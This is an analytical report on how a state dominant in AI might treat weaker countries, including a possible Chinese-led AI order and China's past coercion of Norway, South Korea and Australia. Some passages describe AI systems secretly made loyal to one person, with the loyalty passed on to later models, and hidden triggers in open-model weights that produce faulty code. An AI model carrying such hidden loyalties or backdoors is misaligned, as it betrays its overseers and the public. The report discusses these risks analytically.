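The American record after the Second World War is the best evidence that a hegemon can be benevolent. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. Under the Marshall Plan, which Kindleberger helped to design, the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion over four years, or a little over 1 per cent of American output.

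The United States was not so generous towards its defeated enemies at first. In the spring of 1945, it ordered its commander in Germany to do nothing to revive the German economy beyond what was needed to prevent disease and unrest. It replaced that order in July 1947, when it wanted a prosperous western Europe that could resist the Soviet Union. This suggests that much of its later generosity came from having a dangerous rival.

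Ikenberry's best reply is that the arrangement outlived the Soviet Union. NATO survived, and neither Germany nor Japan turned against the United States. This is good evidence that institutions can reassure a leader's allies, but much weaker evidence about countries that the leader wants to punish.

Guatemala was one of those countries. Its elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, had redistributed unused land belonging to the American-owned United Fruit Company, and the US government suspected him of communism. In 1954 the CIA organised his overthrow. Guatemala, a UN member, appealed to the Security Council, but American diplomats persuaded enough members to keep the complaint off the agenda. Military rule followed, as did a long civil war in which about 200,000 people died or disappeared.

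The United States treated France differently from Guatemala. When President Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command in 1966 and told American troops to leave, they left. The United States had the same constitution and a free press in both cases, but France, unlike Guatemala, had nuclear weapons and made up a large part of the continent that Washington was trying to defend.

The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke has counted more than 60 covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War, including the one in Guatemala. Ikenberry accepts that interventions in Latin America and elsewhere give plenty of material to critics such as Chalmers Johnson, who considered the American "empire" as coercive as the Soviet one. The Nation's *Soft Sells*, a critique of Ikenberry's work, argues that hegemony can simply be a gentler form of domination. Johnson's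 comparison seems too strong for western Europe, where the United States let France go its own way while the Soviet Union sent tanks into Hungary, though the difference would have been harder for a Guatemalan to see in 1954.

A leading state can also decide to stop paying to maintain the international system. Kindleberger thought later generations of Americans might lose the will to lead. Stokes contrasts the older American policy of maintaining the whole system with Donald Trump's preference for separate deals with each country, based on their costs and returns. A country may be a benevolent hegemon for decades and become coercive after an election.

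### What weaker states had to bargain with

The cases of France and Guatemala suggest that powerful states treat people better when they need them. In the past, even the strongest states needed soldiers, taxpayers, allies and trade. AI could reduce all of these needs.

During the Second World War, Britain had to bargain for India's cooperation, which an empire with robot soldiers wouldn't have needed to do. About 2.5 million Indians served in Britain's Indian army during the war. In March 1942, with Japanese troops advancing through Burma, Britain sent the minister Stafford Cripps to Delhi to offer India self-government after the war in return for its cooperation. India's main nationalist party rejected the offer as inadequate, but having made it, Britain could hardly go back to saying that India wasn't ready for self-government. India became independent in 1947.

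A state with such power might not need many taxpayers. Governments that depend on taxes have some reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work. If machines did most of the work, whoever owned them could fund a state without relying on the population, as some governments already do with oil. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after companies found oil there in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor, and its president has been in power since 1979. Norway also has a lot of oil and treats its citizens very well, but it was a stable democracy before it found any, so its voters could already insist on a share.

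Small countries have sometimes won disputes with much larger allies. Iceland had about 220,000 people and no army when it quarrelled with Britain over fishing in the 1970s, but it hosted a NATO base that helped track Soviet submarines. It threatened to close the base and leave the alliance, and in 1976 Britain accepted its 200-mile fishing limit. The threat worked because Britain and its allies faced a powerful rival in the Soviet Union. A state that had defeated or outgrown all its rivals could ignore a similar threat, and AI might also give it other ways to find submarines.

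Trade would probably remain useful for longer. Two countries can gain from trading even if one of them is better at making everything. But if the rest of the world produced only 1 per cent as much as the leader, losing all trade with it would do the leader little harm, unless other countries sold something the leader couldn't make. In the model of Carvalho and colleagues, small countries can make a hegemon follow rules by refusing to take part. If their refusal did the leader little harm, it would lose that reason to follow the rules, as well as the fear of being overtaken.

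### What a dominant state might still need

All this could take a long time, because a state would need huge numbers of chips before it could do without foreign workers, and many countries help to make those chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it buys the mirrors for them from a German company. China refines around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which are essential for many motors and weapons. When China tightened its export controls in October 2025, the United States, despite having the best AI models, agreed to suspend some of its own trade restrictions in exchange for a one-year delay to the controls.

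A supplier's power over its customers tends to weaken with use, because each use gives them more reason to find another source. A state with millions of capable AI engineers could do that faster than anyone has before. It could also seize what it needed. A state can need a place without needing the people who live there. Between 1968 and 1973, Britain removed the entire population of the Chagos Islands, perhaps 2,000 people, so that the United States could have a base on Diego Garcia. Iceland also had land that a superpower wanted for a base, but its government could refuse.

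A dominant state might also want others to accept its right to lead. Governing people who obey willingly takes less effort than watching and threatening them, though automated police would narrow the difference. Legitimacy at home could matter more. Voters sometimes punish leaders for cruelty abroad, and officials sometimes resign or leak documents over it. These pressures would still restrain a government with AI soldiers, as long as it had to face elections and employ people with consciences.

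So the dependence of strong states on weak ones would probably shrink over some years rather than vanish as soon as someone built AGI. The country of thirty million might have its best chance to bargain early on, while its neighbour still needed its ports, engineers or signature.

### Generosity at 1 per cent

A state that needed nobody might still be kind, because helping everyone else could take only a small share of its output. If its output grew to a hundred times what the world produces today, giving away 1 per cent would provide everyone else with as much as the world now produces, about $117 trillion a year. That is roughly $14,000 for each person alive, which is more than most people now live on. A hundredfold increase would take about 156 years at 3 per cent growth a year, and less than 18 years at 30 per cent.

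A simple model shows how slight goodwill could do nothing at first and a great deal later. Suppose that doubling anyone's income does them the same amount of good whether they are rich or poor (so welfare rises with the logarithm of income). Suppose also that a leading state gives another country's welfare a twentieth of the weight it gives its own. If both countries have an income of 1, the leader gives nothing. It starts giving only when it is more than 20 times as rich. If its income reaches 100 while the other country's is still 1, the gift it most prefers to make is:

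(0.05 × 100 − 1) ÷ 1.05 ≈ 3.8

The leader gives up less than 4 per cent of its income, and the other country's income rises almost fivefold.

The model assumes that extra wealth matters less and less to the leader. A government that wanted as many warships or space colonies as possible might value its hundredth unit of income as much as its first, and give nothing. The leader would also need some goodwill towards the other country, because if it wished that country harm, its wealth would make it easier to afford that too.

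Powerful states have sometimes paid a great deal to help foreigners. Britain spent about 60 years suppressing the Atlantic slave trade, at a cost that the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape put at roughly 1.8 per cent of its national income a year. It was much poorer then than any rich country is now. Over the same period it also fought two wars to force China to open its markets, including its market for opium, so West Africans and the Chinese could have reached very different conclusions about British benevolence.

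A state may stop helping people even when the help costs it little. The American government credits its AIDS programme, PEPFAR, with saving about 25 million lives since 2003. The programme has cost only around 0.02 per cent of American output a year. In January 2025 a new administration froze nearly all foreign aid, which the country could still afford. Some clinics closed within days, though the administration soon let some treatment resume.

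### What money wouldn't settle

The argument that a rich ruler can easily afford to be generous works best for countries that the ruler likes a little or hardly thinks about. A state out of favour has something the ruler wants or does something the ruler dislikes, and the ruler's growing wealth may not resolve either problem. A dispute over islands, for example, could persist however rich the ruler became, because there would still be only one set of islands.

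Some rulers will accept economic losses to impose their beliefs. The Taliban have kept Afghan girls out of secondary school since 2021, even though Afghanistan is one of the poorest countries in the world and UNICEF estimated that the ban cost it about 2.5 per cent of its output in the first year. A government that cares this much about how other people live could enforce its views much more widely if it were a hundred times richer.

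A ruler may also fear what weaker states could become. After Carthage lost its second war with Rome, it had to pay Rome silver for 50 years. It recovered so well that after ten years it offered to pay off the whole debt. Rome refused, and its leaders later used the city's new prosperity as an argument for destroying it. A dominant AI power might likewise worry that a country it had made rich would build a rival AI.

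Supporters of American dominance have suggested a bargain to address this fear. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reports that Aschenbrenner wants the United States to make China and other adversaries an offer once it is clearly going to win the AI race. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted limits on the spread of dangerous AI. This would be far better for them than conquest, but they might be giving up the technology they would need if the United States later broke its promise.

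Generosity can become a means of control. In the model above, the poorer country ends up with an income of 4.8, of which 3.8 is a gift, so the leader could cut that income by nearly four-fifths just by stopping the payments. If the leader then asked for troops to leave or a newspaper to close, the poorer country's government might agree at once, without any threat of force.

Some countries have turned down such an arrangement. In 1958 Charles de Gaulle offered France's African colonies a choice between joining a new French-led community and immediate independence. Guinea's leader, Sékou Touré, said his people preferred poverty in freedom to riches in slavery, and about 95 per cent of voters chose independence. France immediately stopped its aid and withdrew its officials, teachers and doctors, who took equipment and files with them. Guinea was small and poor and could not have threatened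 France, so the response looks more like revenge, or a warning to other colonies, than self-defence.

Touré went on to run a brutal dictatorship, so national independence didn't make Guineans free. But they had chosen independence knowing it would cost them money. If we called a rich but subject country well treated, we would ignore the kind of freedom that Sparrow defends in his argument about friendly AI.

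### Who would be running the state

The institutions in charge of a state before it became dominant might not be in charge afterwards. Amadori and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether a state that won an AI race could stay stable internally. An AI system able to defeat foreign armies might also help a few people to defeat their own country's police, courts and parliament.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines this danger, starting from the fact that seizing power has always required many people's help. On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Some officers did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out, and parliament voted against martial law within three hours. If the soldiers had been machines built to obey the president, they might have emptied the building before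 the vote.

Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers, one of which is that a head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him. Another is that someone secretly makes AI systems loyal to himself. An executive at an AI company might do this without holding public office, and if the company's AI helped build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The army might then buy thousands of robots without knowing whom they would obey in a crisis.

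The remaining danger is that a few people have far better AI than anyone else. They could run millions of copies to plan a coup, break into government networks, design weapons and work out which officials they could bribe or persuade. Other people in the country might have only last year's models. An elected leader could also use the same AI to weaken courts, rig elections and remove opponents one at a time, without anything that looks like a traditional coup.

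Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and an attempt could fail because data centres still need staff and electricity, rival agencies watch one another, and developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders. But a project racing to overtake a foreign rival would have strong reasons for secrecy, which would leave fewer people able to notice preparations for a coup.

A foreign government therefore can't assume that the state it has studied will be in charge. As an invented example, suppose it thinks, from their institutions, that one country would have an 80 per cent chance of treating it decently and another a 40 per cent chance. Each country also has a 50 per cent chance of being taken over by a small group, and either group would have a 30 per cent chance of treating it decently. The overall chances become 55 per cent and 35 per cent, so the gap between the countries falls from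 40 points to 20. Whenever both countries face the same risk from similar groups, the gap shrinks by a percentage equal to that risk.

A country with independent courts, several competing AI companies and an army used to refusing illegal orders would probably be harder for a small group to take over than one without them. Its constitution would then protect foreigners mainly by preventing such a takeover. If that failed, its clauses on free speech and fair trials would be a poor guide to how the new rulers would behave. Germany's democratic constitution of 1919 formally remained in force under Hitler.

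Culture is an even weaker guide. North and South Korea shared a language and centuries of history before 1945, and within a few decades one was a hereditary dictatorship and the other a democracy. People who seize power illegally are also unlikely to be typical of their culture, because most people wouldn't try. They would have made enemies at home, and might treat any foreign country that sheltered those enemies as a threat.

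The most useful intelligence for the country of thirty million might be who can change the instructions given to its neighbour's military AI, and how many other people would have to know about the change.

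## What a Chinese-led AI order could look like

If the neighbour in the island dispute were China, the smaller country could at least read Beijing's plans for AI. Since 2023 the Chinese government has published an initiative and an action plan and launched a treaty. It does not propose to rule anyone in any of them. But governments rarely announce such an ambition, so it also matters where China's models, chips and money are going.

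### Supplier, equal or ruler

"Chinese leadership in AI" can mean three very different things.

China might supply most of the AI that other countries use. Hospitals in those countries would run Chinese models in data centres full of Chinese chips, and their engineers would follow standards that Chinese companies had drafted. Good models at a low price would be enough, even if they weren't the best. This would bring China money and influence, but not much power to command other governments. Google's Android runs most of the world's smartphones, but that doesn't let Google choose other countries' leaders.

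China might match the United States in AI capability, and it could do so without many foreign customers. The Soviet Union had roughly matched American nuclear forces by the early 1970s, although hardly anyone outside its bloc wanted its computers. Near-parity would make it hard for either power to dictate to the other, but a small country bordering one of them might be no safer.

Or China might gain a decisive strategic advantage and get its way against everyone, including the United States.

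Downloads, cloud contracts and votes on technical standards are evidence about whether China is becoming the world's main AI supplier. The quality of its best models, its number of chips, and how widely its companies and army use AI are better measures of parity with America. To gain a decisive advantage, China would probably have to neutralise American nuclear weapons or outgrow the rest of the world, and there is no good public evidence that it is close to either. Its best models trail America's by months, and it is short of chips.

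### What Beijing proposes

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad. In the official text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks all countries to give development and security equal weight, says that anyone supplying AI abroad should respect the receiving country's sovereignty and laws, and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. A copy published by the law firm Akin Gump, also titled *Global AI Governance Initiative*, includes a line against "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, which is presumably a complaint about American export controls.

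These promises would suit many governments, particularly those tired of lectures from Washington, but they would do less for the country with the disputed islands. A promise to respect sovereignty doesn't settle which country the islands belong to, and if Beijing considered them Chinese, it could seize them without thinking it had broken its word. Beijing also regards Taiwan as an internal matter, so its policy of non-interference gives Taiwan no protection.

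In July 2025, three days after Donald Trump's administration published a plan for winning the AI race, China released its 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. China offered to help poorer countries build data centres, power supplies and networks, to share open-source models, and to train people to use them. China also wanted countries to agree on technical standards through existing international bodies, with the United Nations as the main forum for AI rules.

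At the same conference, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Chinese officials called a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. Its purposes include making AI available to all and expanding international cooperation, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The state broadcaster CCTV reported that eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of July.

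By November the organisation had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. China had become the first to ratify the agreement, and a foreign ministry spokesman told the state news agency Xinhua that China was still working to get the organisation running. Russia's government accepted the agreement that month. Klerk, a Russian business site, says the agreement took effect on 26 November, though this may refer only to Russia's own decree. Members have apparently begun to meet, since Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing.

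WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. It doesn't seem able to command anyone. In July Xinhua reported that members would remain free to cooperate with outsiders and would face no "unnecessary" restrictions on their own AI. The organisation will concentrate on training, joint research and connecting buyers and sellers of AI.

*The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that WAICO can influence how the world uses AI without any formal authority. This seems plausible. An official who learned about AI on a course in Shanghai, using Chinese software, may well order the same software for her ministry. But signing up does not show loyalty to China. Vietnam has signed, even though it disputes islands in the South China Sea with China. No country from the G7 or the EU was among the original 29 signatories.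 In November China's ambassador to Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, though some see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of AI and chips.

### Talks with Washington

China and the United States also held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he and Trump agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel might have been useful if the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese power company instead, because Beijing would have wanted to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate. In The Straits Times' *What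 to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would answer the calls.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would be a much broader commitment than Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would do little for a weaker country, because a general could satisfy it by reading and signing an AI system's plan for seizing the islands.

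Otherwise the meeting produced little. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted China's use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and China had threatened to retaliate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

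Beijing tells developing countries that everyone should have a say in governing AI, and it has long taken part in UN talks on autonomous weapons. But the understanding Bessent described was between China and the United States alone. The Soviet Union and the United States negotiated limits on their nuclear missiles in the same way, and bilateral talks may be sensible here too, since these two governments have the most dangerous systems. If the two powers were near parity, though, they might settle the most important questions between themselves, leaving other states to learn the results afterwards.

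### How far Chinese AI has spread

China has been most successful abroad with open-weight models. Researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American developers with about 16 per cent. On OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models, Chinese open models rose from about 1 per cent of weekly use in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13 per cent over the year.

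In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its language model for South-East Asia built on Alibaba's Qwen, after earlier versions had used American models. Singapore is a close military partner of the United States, so it presumably chose Qwen for how well it handled the region's languages. That choice is stronger evidence of Qwen's quality than download counts are.

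In January 2026 Microsoft, which sells rival products, estimated that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI company, had 56 per cent of the market in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. American companies restrict or don't offer their services in those countries, so DeepSeek had little competition there. Microsoft also found fairly heavy use of DeepSeek in parts of Africa, where a free model appeals to users.

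All these figures have weaknesses. Download counts don't measure use, because one engineer can download a model fifty times while a bank can download it once and use it for a million customers. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for cheap models, while large companies often buy directly from American suppliers. According to *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open models than the leading closed ones.

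Chinese cloud services have spread much less. According to Synergy Research Group, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 60 per cent of the world market in late 2025, while Alibaba had around 4 per cent, largely from customers in China.

China has exported hardly any of its own AI chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to Chinese customers. The month before, a Malaysian deputy minister had announced that her country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office withdrew the announcement a day later. Anthropic cites an analysis predicting that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That comparison leaves out China's other chipmakers and the American chips that China buys, smuggles or rents. Even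 so, China has too few chips to supply the world's data centres.

### What an open model gives its maker

Suppose the country of thirty million uses a Chinese open model to process its tax returns. Its engineers have downloaded the weights and run them on the tax office's own computers. During the argument over the islands, China could not switch the model off or read the returns, because the model works without connecting to its maker. The engineers could also retrain it, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 to remove the censorship.

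If the tax office had used the same model through a Chinese company's cloud, it would be much more exposed.

| How the country gets Chinese AI | What the supplier might see | What the supplier could cut off |
|---|---|---|
| It runs an open model on its own computers | Nothing, in normal use | Future versions |
| It uses a model in a Chinese company's cloud | Any question or document that officials send | The whole service, at once |
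| It buys a data centre with Chinese chips | Whatever maintenance staff and remote updates can reach | Spare parts, repairs and software updates |

An open model still gives its maker some influence. Developers learn how it behaves and build tools around it, so they will probably try the same company's next model first. Unless somebody retrains it, its answers about history or politics reach people who never chose them. The maker can also tune it to run best on Chinese chips, which could help sell those chips once China has enough to export. A free model also forces American companies to lower their prices, leaving them less money for research.

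The maker could also hide a trigger in the model's weights that makes it write faulty code. This is the hidden loyalty problem, and running the model on one's own computers doesn't solve it. Nobody has publicly shown that a popular Chinese model contains such a trigger. A maker that used one would risk losing its foreign customers if anyone found it.

The easiest thing for China to withhold from a country that is out of favour is the next model. Anthropic says Chinese companies already seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. The country's tax office could keep using the old model, since tax returns don't change much. But the agency defending its networks would need another supplier, because a model that was a year out of date might miss attacks devised with a newer one. The country's influence over China would depend partly on whether it had such a supplier.

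### What China wants

The fullest case that China means to replace American leadership is *The Long Game* (2021) by Rush Doshi, a political scientist who worked on China policy in Biden's White House after finishing the book. Doshi compared decades of Communist Party documents with what China did. He argues that the Party set out to weaken American power over China after the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse. In his account, it began building its own order in Asia after the 2008 financial crisis, and extended that effort worldwide from about 2016, with Brexit and Trump's election.

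Doshi thinks a leading state gets its way through coercion, inducements and legitimacy. On his account, cheap models and data centres would be inducements, and WAICO would supply the legitimacy. A country that depended on the data centres would also be easier to coerce.

David Kang, who studies the history of East Asia, sees the same government very differently. In *What Does China Want?* (2025), he and two co-authors also drew on official Chinese sources, but argued that Beijing's aims are limited and have changed little. In their view, it wants to stay in power at home and to hold or recover territory it considers Chinese, and it has shown little interest in ruling anyone else. Party documents contain enough grand language and enough caution to support either reading, so they probably can't settle the question alone. Kang's view should reassure Brazil, but not a country whose islands Beijing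 considers Chinese.

Kang's historical work suggests what a peaceful Chinese-led order might involve. In *East Asia Before the West* (2010), he counted only two wars among China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam between 1368 and 1841, a much better record than Europe's. The other three countries mostly accepted that China ranked first. Korean kings sent tribute, used the Chinese calendar and asked the emperor to confirm their title, and in return China generally left them to govern Korea. In this report's terms, that was a fairly light form of hegemony.

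One of the two wars shows what could happen to a state out of favour. In 1400 a minister seized the Vietnamese throne. The Ming emperor sent back a man who claimed to belong to the old royal family, and the new regime killed him. China invaded in 1406 and made Vietnam a province. It took about twenty years of rebellion to end Chinese rule. The rebel leader, Lê Lợi, then sent tribute to the Ming court, and the peace resumed.

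Kang's count also leaves out the peoples to China's north and west, whom China fought constantly. In the 1750s the Qing dynasty destroyed the Dzungars, a Mongol people in what is now Xinjiang, and most of them died. Kang attributes China's more peaceful relations with Korea and Vietnam largely to culture, since they shared Confucian ideas about rank and the nomads didn't. If he is right, the peace depended on the weaker states believing that the hierarchy was proper. Few governments now believe in such a hierarchy, and it isn't obvious that AI would change their minds.

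The philosopher Zhao Tingyang wants to revive *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", a way of doing politics that starts from the whole world instead of from separate states. He argues that the Zhou dynasty, which took power about 3,000 years ago, invented it, and that it had no outside, so nobody was permanently a foreigner or an enemy. Zhao thinks the modern world needs a new version because states pursuing their own interests can't solve global problems, but he doesn't say that China should be in charge of it.

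Zhao also proposes a test for a fair arrangement, "Confucian improvement", which requires each side to gain whenever the other does. This is stricter than what economists call a Pareto improvement, which makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A deal on AI that benefited China and gave its partner nothing would be a Pareto improvement but would fail Zhao's test. Taking the islands would fail both tests, since the smaller country would lose.

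William Callahan, a scholar of international politics, argued in 2008 that Zhao's system would replace the old hegemony with a new one. He thought Zhao put order ahead of freedom and elite rule ahead of democracy. Because the system has no outside, it can't treat those who want to stay out as foreigners and leave them alone, so it has to change them until they fit. Zhao replies that people would join because the system was attractive, but he gives them no clear way to leave. People in a bad version of it would have nowhere to go, as with Bostrom's singleton.

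Callahan's objection is a good one, but it applies to the proposal of a philosopher, Zhao, rather than to government policy. The Chinese government talks of a "community with a shared future for mankind", which sounds a little like *tianxia*, but it also insists on sovereignty and non-interference more firmly than almost any other government. Those principles assume separate states with borders, which Zhao wants to move beyond. A government could still use one set of ideas in speeches and another in practice, as Western empires often did.

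### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by when the company expects AI to be transforming the world. In the scenario the company prefers, the United States has stopped China from smuggling advanced chips, using them in foreign data centres and copying American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and Chinese companies sell abroad only to a few autocracies. In the other scenario, the United States has failed to act and Chinese models are a few months behind. China puts AI to use faster than America, its hackers have broken into important networks in most countries, and data centres run by Huawei and Alibaba are common in poorer countries.

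Anthropic calls this bad outcome an "authoritarian triumph" in which China might even overtake America, but it goes on to describe near-parity in models and a "non-trivial and rapidly growing" Chinese share of the world market. In this scenario, China doesn't disarm anyone or dictate to the United States. It could still do a lot of harm, and Anthropic is right that cheap automated surveillance would help dictators. But the paper doesn't explain how Beijing would get from selling data centres to running other countries.

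Anthropic also has money at stake. It asks Washington to tighten controls on chips, punish companies that copy American models, and promote American AI abroad. All three policies would hurt its Chinese competitors, which charge much less than it does. Anthropic may believe what it says, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for chip controls for years, but its claims still need checking, as a steel company's would if it wanted a tariff.

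Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, where he compares the company to a church. He mocks its changing forecasts. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and the forecast is now 2028. More seriously, Ding argues that new technologies spread slowly. He has studied more than ten that changed whole economies, and each took decades to do so. Electricity changed armies gradually, mostly through communications, transport and supplies. Anthropic, by contrast, says a government could field a new AI capability within weeks.

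Ding also doubts that China is good at putting technology to use. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although Alibaba is a strong supplier. He does not think the world will divide neatly into American and Chinese AI. Perplexity, for example, is an American company that lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On dictatorship, he thinks Anthropic is repeating, in reverse, the mistake of people who expected the internet to make China democratic.

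Ding seems right about the false choice between two futures, and about how much of Anthropic's argument depends on its dates. But the history he cites is less reassuring than he thinks, because AI can help people install more AI, whereas electric motors couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. One of his readers complained that he barely considers that AI might improve itself very quickly. Anthropic also gives an example of fast change. With help from its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Both could be right, Anthropic about hacking, which may change in months because it needs only software, and Ding about armies and factories, which take years to change.

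They also disagree about safety. Anthropic argues that a close race would tempt companies to release models without enough testing, and that a comfortable American lead would make Beijing more willing to cooperate. Ding isn't convinced that a big lead makes AI safer, and points out that tighter chip controls would make cooperation harder. The meetings of 2026 fit both views so far. Chan thinks Trump agreed to talk partly because he was confident of being ahead, but the new controls immediately became another point of dispute.

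### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

Much of the case for the US to race on AI assumes that China is already racing, and some evidence supports this. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Anthropic says the government has since put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, told officials to take *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously, a phrase that can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). DeepSeek's founder says AGI is his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive said his company was working towards superintelligence.

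But *tongyong rengong zhineng* can also mean "general-purpose AI", which describes any chatbot. Companies everywhere also announce grand goals. Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Meta each invested more than that in 2025 alone.

The Chinese government's main AI policy promotes widespread use of AI. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption in 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, in factories, hospitals, schools and offices. Those targets make sense for a government that wants growth. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would probably focus less on smart devices and more on putting every available chip into one very large data centre.

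China's behaviour over chips also suggests that it isn't racing for superintelligence. The United States now allows it to buy Nvidia's H200, a fairly advanced chip, under licence. Bessent says China has ordered few because it wants to develop its own, although he thinks its chipmakers are many years behind. A country racing for superintelligence would be unlikely to turn down good chips to help its own industry. However, Bessent has reasons to play down the sales, and Chinese companies have been renting better chips abroad, so they may care more about speed than their government does.

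A secret project would look different from all this, and outsiders might miss it for a while. It would still need chips, electricity and several hundred of the country's best researchers, some of whom would stop publishing. Chinese companies' growing reluctance to release their best models might be an early sign, or they might only want to make money. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like, which is probably true of Beijing too.

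So the evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI and use it everywhere, but is not making an all-out attempt at superintelligence. Its aims could change quickly if American systems began to improve explosively. The Soviet Union had only a modest atomic bomb project until August 1945. After Hiroshima, Stalin gave the project almost unlimited resources, and with the help of stolen American designs the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.

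## How China has treated states it is in dispute with

China has punished more than a dozen governments since 2010. The country with the disputed islands can learn from these cases what usually angers Beijing and what it took to end the punishment, without having to rely on speeches or theories about Chinese culture. However, none of those governments faced a China with far better AI than everyone else's.

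### Salmon, supermarkets and wine

In October 2010 a committee in Oslo gave the Nobel Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese writer imprisoned for calling for democracy. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government has no say in who wins. China froze diplomatic contacts anyway, broke off talks on a free-trade agreement and tightened health checks on Norwegian salmon until sales collapsed. *Deny, Deflect, Deter* (Reynolds and Goodman, 2023), a study of eight such disputes for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Norway lost between $780 million and $1.3 billion of exports to China from 2011 to 2013, less than 0.3 per cent of its total exports in those years. Much of the salmon reached China through Vietnam, and trade between the two countries hit a record in 2015 while the freeze was still in place.

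Norway's dispute with China lasted six years. Norwegian ministers declined to meet the Dalai Lama, Tibet's exiled spiritual leader, when he visited Oslo in 2014, and in December 2016 Norway signed a statement promising not to support actions that undermined China's "core interests". The two countries then resumed trade talks, which later stalled. Reynolds and Goodman suspect that Norway had wanted to restart these talks more than it wanted to sell salmon.

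South Korea had a shorter dispute with China. In July 2016 it agreed to host THAAD, an American system meant to intercept North Korean missiles, and China complained that the radar could monitor Chinese territory. After the South Korean company Lotte provided the land, China closed about 90 per cent of Lotte's supermarkets in China, supposedly for breaking fire rules. It also curbed group tours to South Korea. Lotte lost an estimated $1.78 billion, and the Bank of Korea estimated that China's measures as a whole had reduced South Korea's growth by about 0.4 percentage points. But South Korea's exports to China rose by about 14 per cent in 2017, because China mostly did not restrict the parts that its own factories needed.

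After about 15 months, South Korea announced that it would not install more THAAD systems, join America's missile defence network or form a three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. Relations then recovered, although South Korea kept the system it already had.

Australia offended China in April 2020 by calling for an independent inquiry into the origins of covid. China restricted imports of Australian barley, beef, cotton, timber, lobster and coal, and put tariffs of more than 200 per cent on Australian wine. Chinese diplomats gave journalists a list of 14 grievances, including hostile reports in the Australian press. Exports of the targeted goods to China fell by about $4 billion in a year, but the Australian Treasury estimated that exporters sold an extra $3.3 billion elsewhere. The net loss was about 0.3 per cent of Australia's exports. China did not restrict imports of Australian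 iron ore, which made up more than 60 per cent of China's iron ore imports.

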